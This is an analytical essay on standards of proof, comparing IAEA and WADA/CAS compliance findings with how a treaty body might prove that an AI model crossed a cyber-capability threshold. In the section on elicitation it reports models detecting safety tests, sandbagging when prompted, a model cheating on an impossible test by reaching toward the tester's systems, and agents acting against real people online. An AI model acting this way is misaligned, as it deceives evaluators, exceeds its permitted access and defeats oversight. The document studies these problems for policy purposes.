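On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran non-compliant, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had not declared. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), says that Iran repeatedly failed to give technically credible explanations for the particles and cleaned up locations in ways consistent with concealment. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material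 and activities at three sites, which had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.

The board found that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself a breach, and that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The second finding makes uncertainty count against the accused state rather than its accuser. The board did not find that Iran had diverted any material, let alone that it was building a bomb.

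Inspectors do not have to prove diversion because, if they did, a state could protect itself by keeping them out. The World Anti-Doping Code deals with the same problem by making it a violation to refuse a doping test. The drawback is that a state that has honestly lost its old records may look the same as one that is hiding something.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026), and the United States also struck them that month. Planning an attack on that scale takes more than a day, so the vote is unlikely to have been its main cause. Iran then suspended cooperation and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association reports a further finding of non-compliance in June 2026. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with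 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

Iran's ambassador called safe access to the sites "materially impossible" because of the strikes. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia and China can each veto action by the council, so the council will probably do nothing.

The complaint about politics has some merit. Without a stated standard, one government can vote for a finding because it is 90 per cent sure, another because it is 55 per cent sure, and a third because it wants better relations with Washington. A written standard would not stop the third, but the board would have to explain how strong it thought the evidence was. The lack of a standard probably mattered little in June 2025, because inspectors can document a refusal to answer their questions much more easily than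 a secret weapons programme. It would matter a great deal if the board accused a state of diversion.

### When WADA accuses a national agency

National anti-doping agencies and sports federations sign the Code and promise to enforce it. If a signatory breaks the rules, WADA first asks it to correct the problem, then sends a formal notice if it does not. If the signatory does not dispute the notice within 21 days, the Code treats it as having admitted the charge. If it does, the case goes to CAS, where WADA has to prove non-compliance "on the balance of probabilities".

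WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025) describes the procedure as mirroring the one for athletes "insofar as is appropriate and practicable", but the standard of proof is one of the differences. From 2027, when an excluded signatory asks to return, the burden of proof also moves from WADA to the signatory. The signatory must prove that it has met the conditions for its return, so it stays out if the arbitrators cannot decide.

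The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) applied the lower standard to Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in December 2020. WADA had earlier declared RUSADA non-compliant, then lifted that declaration in September 2018 on condition that WADA receive authentic data from the Moscow laboratory. According to *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), someone made "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" changes to the data before and while WADA copied it. They deleted evidence of wrongdoing at the laboratory and altered messages to make it look as if the laboratory's former head, Grigory Rodchenkov, had taken part in an extortion scheme. A federal investigative body controlled the laboratory at the time.

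RUSADA argued that WADA had to meet the general Swiss standard of "strict" or "full" proof, under which the arbitrators must be convinced on objective grounds. The panel held that the balance of probabilities applied because the Code specified it. It added that WADA had also met the Swiss standard, so the choice did not affect the result.

WADA did not allege that RUSADA had changed the data, and RUSADA had no authority over the laboratory. The panel still held RUSADA responsible, because signatories have an absolute duty to comply and cannot blame public authorities for a failure. The arbitrators said the system would be "toothless" without that rule, since an unscrupulous government could sabotage testing and leave nobody for WADA to act against.

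Iran's ambassador made a similar excuse when he blamed the air strikes for the lack of access. Strict liability is easier to defend when the penalty reaches those who caused the failure. RUSADA's duty was meant to put pressure on the Russian state, whose investigators controlled the laboratory when the data changed. But holding Iran responsible for the damage to its nuclear sites does nothing to discourage the enemies who bombed them.

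WADA had asked for four years of penalties, but CAS imposed two. Russian athletes could compete as neutrals, with limited use of the national colours and the name Russia. Critics complained that CAS had weakened the sanctions, though Sports Integrity Initiative's *CAS Decision outlines RUSADA’s control by the Russian State* (2021) argues that WADA's own compliance rules left the panel little choice. RUSADA (2021) said it strongly disagreed with the findings but would not challenge the award.

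A lower standard for agencies makes some sense, because a finding of non-compliance does not accuse any individual of doping, and an agency can usually be reinstated by correcting the problem. But athletes may bear much of the consequences. RUSADA objected that WADA's proposals would make Russian athletes prove their innocence before they could compete. The panel answered that a measure is a sanction against athletes only if it responds to their own misconduct.

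That distinction does not reduce the loss to a clean gymnast who missed the Olympics, and anyone weighing the harm from a wrongful finding should include that loss. The objection has less force in RUSADA's case because the arbitrators were convinced to the stricter standard, rather than only 60 per cent sure that somebody had tampered with the data.

### What are the lower standards for?

| Decision | Standard | Where it comes from | What a finding can lead to |
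|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ: a state committed genocide | "Fully conclusive" evidence | The court's own judgments | Legal responsibility, possibly compensation |
| ICJ: a state failed to prevent or punish genocide | High certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" | The court's own judgments | Legal responsibility, orders to comply |
| CAS: a signatory broke the Code | Balance of probabilities | The Code | Fines, loss of flag and events, exclusion |
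| OPCW investigators: who carried out an attack | "Reasonable grounds" | The practice of fact-finding bodies | A report to member states and the UN |
| IAEA board: a state broke its safeguards agreement | None stated | Not applicable | Demands for access, referral to the Security Council |

International bodies mostly use low standards for decisions that lead to further investigation. Routine inspections need no evidence of wrongdoing, just as testers can visit Marta without suspecting her. Investigators who report an attack, or a board that demands access to a site, need some evidence but can correct a mistake later. The ICJ's judgments are final, and they can hold a state responsible for some of the worst things a government can do.

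The formula for weighing errors supports this arrangement. If missing a secret weapons programme is four times as bad as sending inspectors to a site where they find nothing, the inspectors should go when there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the programme exists. A court that thinks wrongly condemning a state for genocide is much worse than wrongly clearing it should require a far higher probability before ruling against the state.

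The arrangement works only if someone re-examines the evidence before the serious consequences begin. The OPCW's members took away Syria's vote after a report based on reasonable grounds, without a trial. The Security Council, which is also not a court, can impose sanctions after a referral without deciding whether the evidence meets any particular standard. A state may therefore suffer the full penalty on proof that the investigators considered sufficient only for a report.

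## What would have to be proved to show that an AI model crossed a threshold?

Suppose a treaty bans any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The ban sets a capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability at which a rule, safeguard or ban applies. To show that a developer's model crossed it, an inspector has to prove that the rule covers what the model did, that the developer is responsible for the version tested, and that the test measured the banned ability. The inspector also has to prove that the result was not due to luck or a fault in the test, and that the test conditions match those in the rule. One of these claims can fail while all the others hold, as with the growth hormone limits in Andrus Veerpalu's case.

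### The wording of the threshold

Some developers already have their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules about dangerous abilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

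Vague terms cause little trouble when a company interprets them itself. A tribunal would have to decide how many systems are "many", how well protected a "hardened" one must be, and how often the model must succeed, which the definition leaves open. Even a 2 per cent success rate would give an attacker who makes 50 attempts about a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes one such estimate, for tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability using at most 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The same model would get a different score if the institute changed the reliability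 or the token limit. A legal threshold also needs to specify both, or the two sides can each run a fair test and reach opposite results.

### Which model did the inspector test?

A developer may have many versions of a model, whereas a rower's urine sample comes from one body. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version with the same name succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But if a rule set the limit at a 50 per cent success rate, the developer could reasonably ask which version the inspector had tested and which one customers were using.

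The same version of a model can also do different things for different users. OpenAI's published results for its Astra model came from a setting meant for approved security specialists, which refuses fewer requests than the ordinary product. That setting is right for a rule about what the model could do if someone stole it or bypassed its safeguards, but a rule about what any customer can do with it would require testing the ordinary product.

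### Does the test measure the ability?

Evaluators used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a planted flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models, and rarely include the monitoring a real defender would have. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. The one Mythos attacked, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

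Two British government bodies, DSIT and NCSC, warned in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Models may also have seen the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

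Good tests can also give quite different impressions of one model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. A prosecutor would cite the result on the hard challenges, and a defence lawyer the result on the Elite ones. The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so either the samples were small or the labels do not track difficulty for an AI very well. A rule that banned models that can solve "hard" challenges would have the same problem.

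### Why success proves more than failure

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance in a test. They choose the instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts, and a poor choice of any of these can hide an ability. A model that breaks into the network by fair means has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens just before the last step. Doping tests have a similar asymmetry, since a sample may be clean only because the drug has already left the body.

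Suppose a model is as likely as not to have the banned ability, and that a model without it never passes the test. If a careless test brings out the ability 60 per cent of the time when present, a model that fails still has about a 29 per cent chance of having it. With a thorough test that brings it out 95 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. An inspector therefore needs only one pass to show that a model crossed the threshold, but a developer who wants to show that it did not has to prove that the testers tried hard to bring out the ability.

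A developer also has a reason not to try very hard, because it could lose the product if the result is strong. The model's own behavior may also make the test less reliable. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that newer models can often tell when they are being tested. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that models could underperform on purpose when prompted to, though at the time the institute had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Evaluators can look for deliberate failure in the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but in December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening.

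Success needs checking too, because a model may cheat. The AI Security Institute once set up a cyber test wrongly, so that nobody could have solved it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems. Anyone who counted only failures in that test would have learned nothing about the model's hacking ability. If the attempt had worked and the inspector had looked only at the score, the model would have appeared to solve an impossible task. (It would also have shown some skill at hacking, though not the skill the test was meant to measure.)

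### Thirteen tasks out of twenty

Suppose the rule bans any model whose true success rate on a given type of task, meaning the share it would solve in the long run, is above 50 per cent. An inspector gives a model 20 such tasks and it solves 13, or 65 per cent. Twenty tasks give only a rough estimate of the true rate.

One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

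Here *p* is the observed rate, 0.65, *n* is the number of tasks, 20, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. If inspectors repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. This one includes rates below 50 per cent, so a scientist following the usual convention would not say that the test had shown a breach.

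But a tribunal wants to know how likely a breach is, which the interval does not measure. The tribunal can calculate this with Bayes' theorem if it is willing to state what it believed before the test. The simplest assumption is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After 13 successes and 7 failures, the probability of each possible rate *r* is proportional to *r*¹³(1 − *r*)⁷. The probability that *r* is above 0.5, and so that there was a breach, is about 90 per cent. That would meet a standard of proof set at 80 per cent, but not one set at 95 per cent.

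| Tasks solved out of 20 | Probability that the true rate is above 50 per cent | Passes 80 per cent? | Passes 95 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.8 per cent | No | No |
| 12 | 80.8 per cent | Yes | No |
| 13 | 90.5 per cent | Yes | No |
| 14 | 96.1 per cent | Yes | Yes |

The two standards are only two tasks apart, and an inspector who wants to meet the higher one could run more tasks. If a model solved 65 per cent of 100 tasks, rather than 65 per cent of 20, the probability of a breach would be well over 99 per cent. An inspector with access to the model can usually repeat the test, whereas an anti-doping laboratory cannot get a new urine sample from a day that has passed.

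The calculation depends heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior implies a 50 per cent chance of a breach before any testing. If the tribunal had good reason to start at 10 per cent, for instance because similar models had all fallen far short, the same 13 successes would raise the probability to only about 52 per cent.

It also treats the tasks as independent. If the same trick solves several of them, a model that has learned it will succeed at them all, and 20 tasks may provide only as much evidence as ten. With the same success rate, the probability of a breach would then be about 82 per cent. If the tasks are independent but the model cheated on two of its 13 successes, only 11 remain and the probability falls to 67 per cent. An inspector who tests five models, each with a true rate of exactly 50 per cent, has about an even chance of seeing at least one solve 13 or more tasks.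 A tribunal should therefore ask how many tests were run, including those that the inspector did not report.

Poor elicitation weakens the developer's defence, because the model's best rate may be higher than the inspector measured. Running more tasks would not fix poor elicitation or a test that measures the wrong thing. The tribunal has to judge those problems separately, and they may well matter more than the difference between 90 and 95 per cent.

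### The Zero Energy test

A recent British test shows how such a dispute might go. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route built in for models to find.

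The institute gave the models an ordinary attacker's computer connected to the network, but no login details. Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research department. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models worked out and tested their own theories about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

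GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That run also used about 73 million tokens, roughly 29 times the limit in the institute's February estimate. A rule that capped the token budget at that limit might not count these successes.

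OpenAI has no reason to dispute the result, since it had already rated both models Critical. But suppose a treaty banned models that meet the "end-to-end" part of OpenAI's definition more than half the time, and the company wanted to dispute the result.

An objection to the sample size would fail. With a uniform prior, 12 successes out of 12 put the probability that the true rate is above 50 per cent at about 99.99 per cent. Even if the tribunal counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure, the figure for that model would be about 99.8 per cent. However, all the runs took place on the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the models can reliably break into that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the models would break into other hardened networks, because the institute has tested only one.

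OpenAI could also argue that the institute tested the wrong product. The tests ran from 10 to 13 November on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. This argument would be a good defence to a charge of selling a dangerous service, but a poor one to a charge of building a model with the banned ability, because safeguards limit who can use an ability without removing it.

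The company might do better to argue that Zero Energy was not really hardened. The range had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders. The institute had also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. Zorz adds that the network was small, had no real users and kept everything on the premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It is unknown whether any of these differences would have stopped the models. An inspector could reply that the NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity centre, had helped review the design, and that many real companies are less well protected.

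OpenAI's best argument would be the setup error. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems directly, without first taking over a machine on the network's outer edge. Thesis9 reports that, by the institute's account, the models in effect started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network after getting inside, but weaker evidence that they can carry out the whole attack from outside, which "end-to-end" seems to require.

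The doping rules offer a sensible way to handle this. Under them, a laboratory mistake can shift the burden of proof to the accuser. A router that let the models skip a stage of the attack could reasonably have caused their success, so the inspector would have to show that they would have succeeded anyway. The inspector could check this fairly easily by fixing the router and running the test again. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

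Other test conditions put the models at a disadvantage. They had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test used the internet to act against real people. No human helped the models, and better software around them or a bigger budget might have improved their results. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do under those conditions, but the router may have made the floor slightly too high.

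The institute said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and OpenAI's own expert-led tests also supported it. In those tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. An inspector with all of this evidence would not have to rely on Zero Energy alone. But OpenAI produced the evidence from its own tests, and a developer contesting the charge would probably disclose less.

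### Acting without proof of a crossing

Developers have often applied safeguards before they could show that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for biological and other weapons. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but said it could no longer rule this out. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

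In August 2026, OpenAI did the same with Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, the company believed that Astra met it.

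Astra may have been no better at hacking in September than in early August, but the evidence had changed, and OpenAI acted before all of it was in. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, precautions apply by default, unless the developer is sure enough that the model lacks the ability. If being sure means 95 per cent, a 6 per cent chance that a model is Critical triggers them. This rule suits AI capability findings because a model's failure on a test proves little about whether it lacks the ability.

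The phrase has no number attached, though, and taken literally it would cover almost anything, because nobody can completely rule out that a model has some ability that no tester has found. The developer decides when its doubts are serious enough, and it can change the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Such a requirement would give outsiders something to check, which a bare statement of doubt does not.

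### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids much of the difficulty by starting from the amount of computation used to train a model. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can change that figure and can also designate a model below it as subject to the extra duties.

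Engineers often estimate training computation with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption would apply. The developer can calculate this before training begins, and the Commission can check it against the records without testing the model, so poor elicitation can't affect the result. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of any particular ability. A model trained mostly on weather data could use a great deal of computation and be useless at hacking, while a smaller model trained for hacking could stay below the threshold.

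Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the figure, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The Commission rejects the argument if it is not "sufficiently substantiated", and the extra duties then apply, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The model can stay on the market, so a mistaken classification does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

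The arrangement resembles the Code's presumption that WADA's decision limits are valid, except that here the party challenging the presumption holds the evidence. An AI developer has the model itself and its own training records and test results, so it is better placed than an athlete to carry the burden of proof. But it has to prove that the model lacks a capability. Even an honest developer with a harmless model can offer little except tests in which the model didn't show the capability, and the Commission would be right to ask how hard the testers had tried to elicit it.

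## Which standard of proof should govern a finding against an AI developer?

A treaty could attach far heavier consequences to a finding than the European rules do, ranging from a month's halt to an air strike on a data centre. The authority should need more certainty for the more severe consequences, but the published proposals contain little about proof.

### What do existing proposals require?

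The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone can do so safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training above 10²². They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, also limits computation. Like the European presumption, a computation limit makes a violation much easier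 to prove than a limit on ability would.

An AI's abilities still matter in parts of the institute's draft. If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the treaty's technical body can pause a training run until it considers the run safe. "Credible information" about dangerous work can justify an inspection. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, can determine that a country has violated the treaty. It may then call for sanctions or require the country to give up AI hardware. The draft doesn't specify a standard of proof for that determination.

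Under the draft, a member country that has "credible evidence" of an illegal superintelligence project may, as a last resort, sabotage it, seize its chips or attack it. The council reviews the action afterwards. The draft uses almost the same words for the evidence needed to justify an inspection as for the evidence needed to justify an air strike, and it sets no standard of proof for the decision that most resembles a trial.

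The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". It mentions no way to rebut this presumption, whereas the World Anti-Doping Code lets an athlete who tests positive for a steroid try to disprove intent. One defence of the presumption is that a developer with a harmless purpose, such as medical research, can ask for an exemption before starting.

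In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. A British bill has the same aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't specify a standard of proof. But violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), and American courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for any criminal conviction.

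The criminal standard may protect developers less than it seems to, because the bill also bans "precursor" traits. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. One trait is enough for the ban to apply, and the sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research. A prosecutor might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model has the trait without showing that it is anywhere near superintelligent. The CAS panel in the Chinese swimmers' case warned that a standard of proof does not determine which facts the accuser must prove.

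Some proposals punish a failure to cooperate. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would ban a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it met certain duties, including giving the government detailed information about the system. A violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government would have to prove that the developer broke those duties, which is much easier than proving what its model can do.

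Neither the draft treaty's article on disputes nor Sanders and Casar's summary mentions the comfortable satisfaction standard, so the case for applying it to AI has to rest on sports law and on what courts and inspectors do in comparable disputes.

### How costly is each mistake?

The formula for weighing errors divides the cost of a wrongful finding by the combined cost of a wrongful finding and a missed one. Suppose a treaty bans models that can break into a well-defended company network, and a first test suggests that a new model can do it. The treaty authority could halt the model for a month and test it further. Call the harm from a wrongful halt one unit. Most models above the threshold might never cause a disaster, but if one in 100 did, and the disaster cost 900 units, a missed crossing would cost nine units on average. The bar for a halt is then:

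1 / (1 + 9) = 10 per cent

The authority could also take away the developer's licence permanently. Suppose that does 36 units of harm if the developer is innocent. Letting a guilty developer keep its licence does nine, mainly because other developers will take the ban less seriously. The wrongful finding is now four times as costly as the missed one:

36 / (36 + 9) = 80 per cent

With a 10 per cent bar, the authority might halt nine harmless models for every dangerous one. That is still acceptable on these assumptions, because nine wrongful halts do as much harm as missing one dangerous model.

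A halt also gives the authority time to learn more. Suppose it is 20 per cent sure of a crossing and then runs a better test, which 95 per cent of models with the ability pass and 5 per cent of models without it pass. If the model passes, the authority will be about 83 per cent sure, which is enough to take away the licence. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 1 per cent and the halt should end.

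The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. If the loss from the disaster is 900 million units rather than 900, the probability needed to justify a halt falls to about one in nine million, and no test could show that a model was safe enough. An authority that believes this would do better to ban the whole activity, as the institute's draft does with large training runs, than to hold hearings about individual models.

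### Should the bar be 50, 80 or 95 per cent?

The balance of probabilities has a precedent in sport, since WADA only has to meet that standard when it accuses a national anti-doping agency of breaking the Code. A developer is more like the agency than like Marta, the rower, because it is an organisation, it can often correct the problem, and a finding against it need not brand any individual as a cheat. But the standard is right only if a false finding and a missed crossing are equally bad. If a missed crossing is much worse than a short halt, 50 per cent is too high a bar for ordering the halt. If a finding would put the developer out of business, 50 per cent is probably too low. The standard suits consequences in between, such as a year of closer monitoring.

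Comfortable satisfaction suits the permanent penalties better. CAS developed it for tribunals that rely on technical evidence, have weaker powers than the police and can end someone's career. CAS awards show how to deal with faulty laboratory work and innocent explanations. The standard also isn't part of any country's criminal law, which might make it easier to use in a treaty that both American and Chinese lawyers have to apply.

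The vagueness of the comfortable satisfaction standard would do more damage in AI cases than in sport. CAS arbitrators have seen many doping cases, which gives them some shared sense of how much evidence is enough. An AI tribunal would have no earlier cases to learn from. A treaty could reduce this problem by stating, as a rough percentage, how probable a violation must be to meet the standard.

Proof beyond reasonable doubt is appropriate when the penalty is prison, because the person convicted can never get the lost years back. That standard is hard to defend for a fine that a large developer could easily pay, and it would reward developers whose models are difficult to test.

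Criminal penalties for recklessness could also discourage honesty. OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and a prosecutor might use a statement like that as evidence that a company knew of the risk. The company's lawyers would then have good reason to advise engineers not to write down their doubts. A treaty could protect developers that promptly report a suspected crossing and stop work, while still punishing those that carry on.

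All three standards also leave open the possibility that a tribunal finds each disputed fact proven but remains too unsure of the charge as a whole. Suppose the inspector must prove five independent facts, including that the test measured the banned ability and that the developer is responsible for the version tested. A tribunal that is 80 per cent sure of each fact is only about 33 per cent sure of all five. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, it is about 77 per cent sure of all five. This matters less in an ordinary steroid case, where the parties usually dispute only one or two facts. For AI cases, the treaty should state that the standard applies to the whole charge.

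### When are reasonable grounds enough?

Inspectors who need strong proof before entering a data centre may never get it, because the proof is inside. A "reasonable grounds" standard avoids this problem by requiring less evidence for entry. An unnecessary inspection takes some of the developer's time and may expose some secrets, but the inspectors can leave if they find nothing.

Governments could use the same evidence to justify something much worse, which was also a danger when Syria lost its vote at the chemical weapons organisation. The institute's draft would allow military action on "credible evidence". The institute would answer that waiting for better proof could be fatal. It describes the creation of superintelligence by a country outside the treaty as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

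But an attack on a nuclear-armed country might cause that exchange. Suppose the two disasters are equally bad and the project would certainly succeed if left alone. Suppose also that an attack would certainly stop it but has a 30 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The attack carries that risk even if the accusation is true, so the simple formula no longer applies. Attacking makes sense only if the accusation is more than 30 per cent likely to be true. If the attack might fail, the threshold should be higher. Even if a later review condemns a mistaken attack, it can't undo the damage.

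### Should the developer have to prove its model is safe?

Medicines regulators make a company show that a drug is safe before selling it, and a company whose drug fails isn't regarded as guilty of anything. Casar made a similar comparison when he said that relying on AI companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, under the American bill, a new federal department would require developers to submit plans in advance and get final approval before public deployment. The developer also holds most of the evidence.

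A rule that assigns the burden of proof also needs a standard of proof. If a developer must show with 90 per cent certainty that its model is below the threshold, it loses whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10 per cent. Given the same evidence, an inspector who may halt any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of having crossed would stop the same models. The burden matters more when there is little evidence, because the side that carries it loses if nobody runs a good test. Putting the burden on the developer therefore gives it a reason to pay for a good test.

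Its main drawback is that nobody can prove the complete absence of an ability. A small company may not be able to afford the tests, and an authority that dislikes a developer can always ask for one more. An approved list of tests, with a deadline for the authority's answer, would limit these problems. The requirement could also apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, as the European duties normally do.

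Failing to prove safety should lead only to a refusal of permission. If the authority also fined the developer, it would be punishing the developer for a gap in the evidence, as happens when an athlete is banned for four years because she cannot explain a trace of steroid.

### A separate bar for each consequence

A treaty could set several bars, each based on how bad the two mistakes would be.

| Consequence | Which mistake is worse, and by how much | Bar | Nearest legal standard |
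|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Missed crossing, 19 times | 5 per cent | Reasonable grounds |
| One-month halt | Missed crossing, 9 times | 10 per cent | Reasonable grounds |
| A year of closer monitoring | Equally bad | 50 per cent | Balance of probabilities |
| Permanent loss of licence | Wrongful finding, 4 times | 80 per cent | Comfortable satisfaction |
| Prison | Wrongful finding, 19 times | 95 per cent | Beyond reasonable doubt |

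The match with the legal standards is loose, especially for reasonable grounds, which has no agreed percentage. Still, using several standards of proof lets an authority act early without pretending to be sure, which is hard to do with a single standard.

The arrangement can fail if a temporary measure becomes permanent. The institute's draft sets no time limit on a pause for "worrisome" capabilities. A developer might spend two years under an order that required only 10 per cent certainty. By then its model would be worthless and its investors would have left. Athletes face the same problem with provisional suspensions, which can keep them out of competition for a season before anyone proves a violation.

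The standard of proof for keeping a model halted should rise over time only if the harm from the halt grows faster than the danger it prevents. That may happen if the developer is close to bankruptcy, or if companies have since repaired the weaknesses the model could exploit. Raising the standard automatically each month would not be quite right, because a dangerous model returned to use can also do harm every month. The authority could at least be required to renew the order every month, show what it has tested since the last renewal, and compensate the developer if the suspicion proves wrong.

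### Seriousness pulls both ways

In sport, lawyers usually cite the seriousness of an allegation as a reason to demand more proof. For AI, it could also be a reason to demand less. Suppose the authority suspects that a second model could help someone design a pandemic virus. This accusation is worse than the one about hacking, so an innocent developer needs more protection from it. But everyone else also needs more protection from the model, because it would be more dangerous if the accusation were true.

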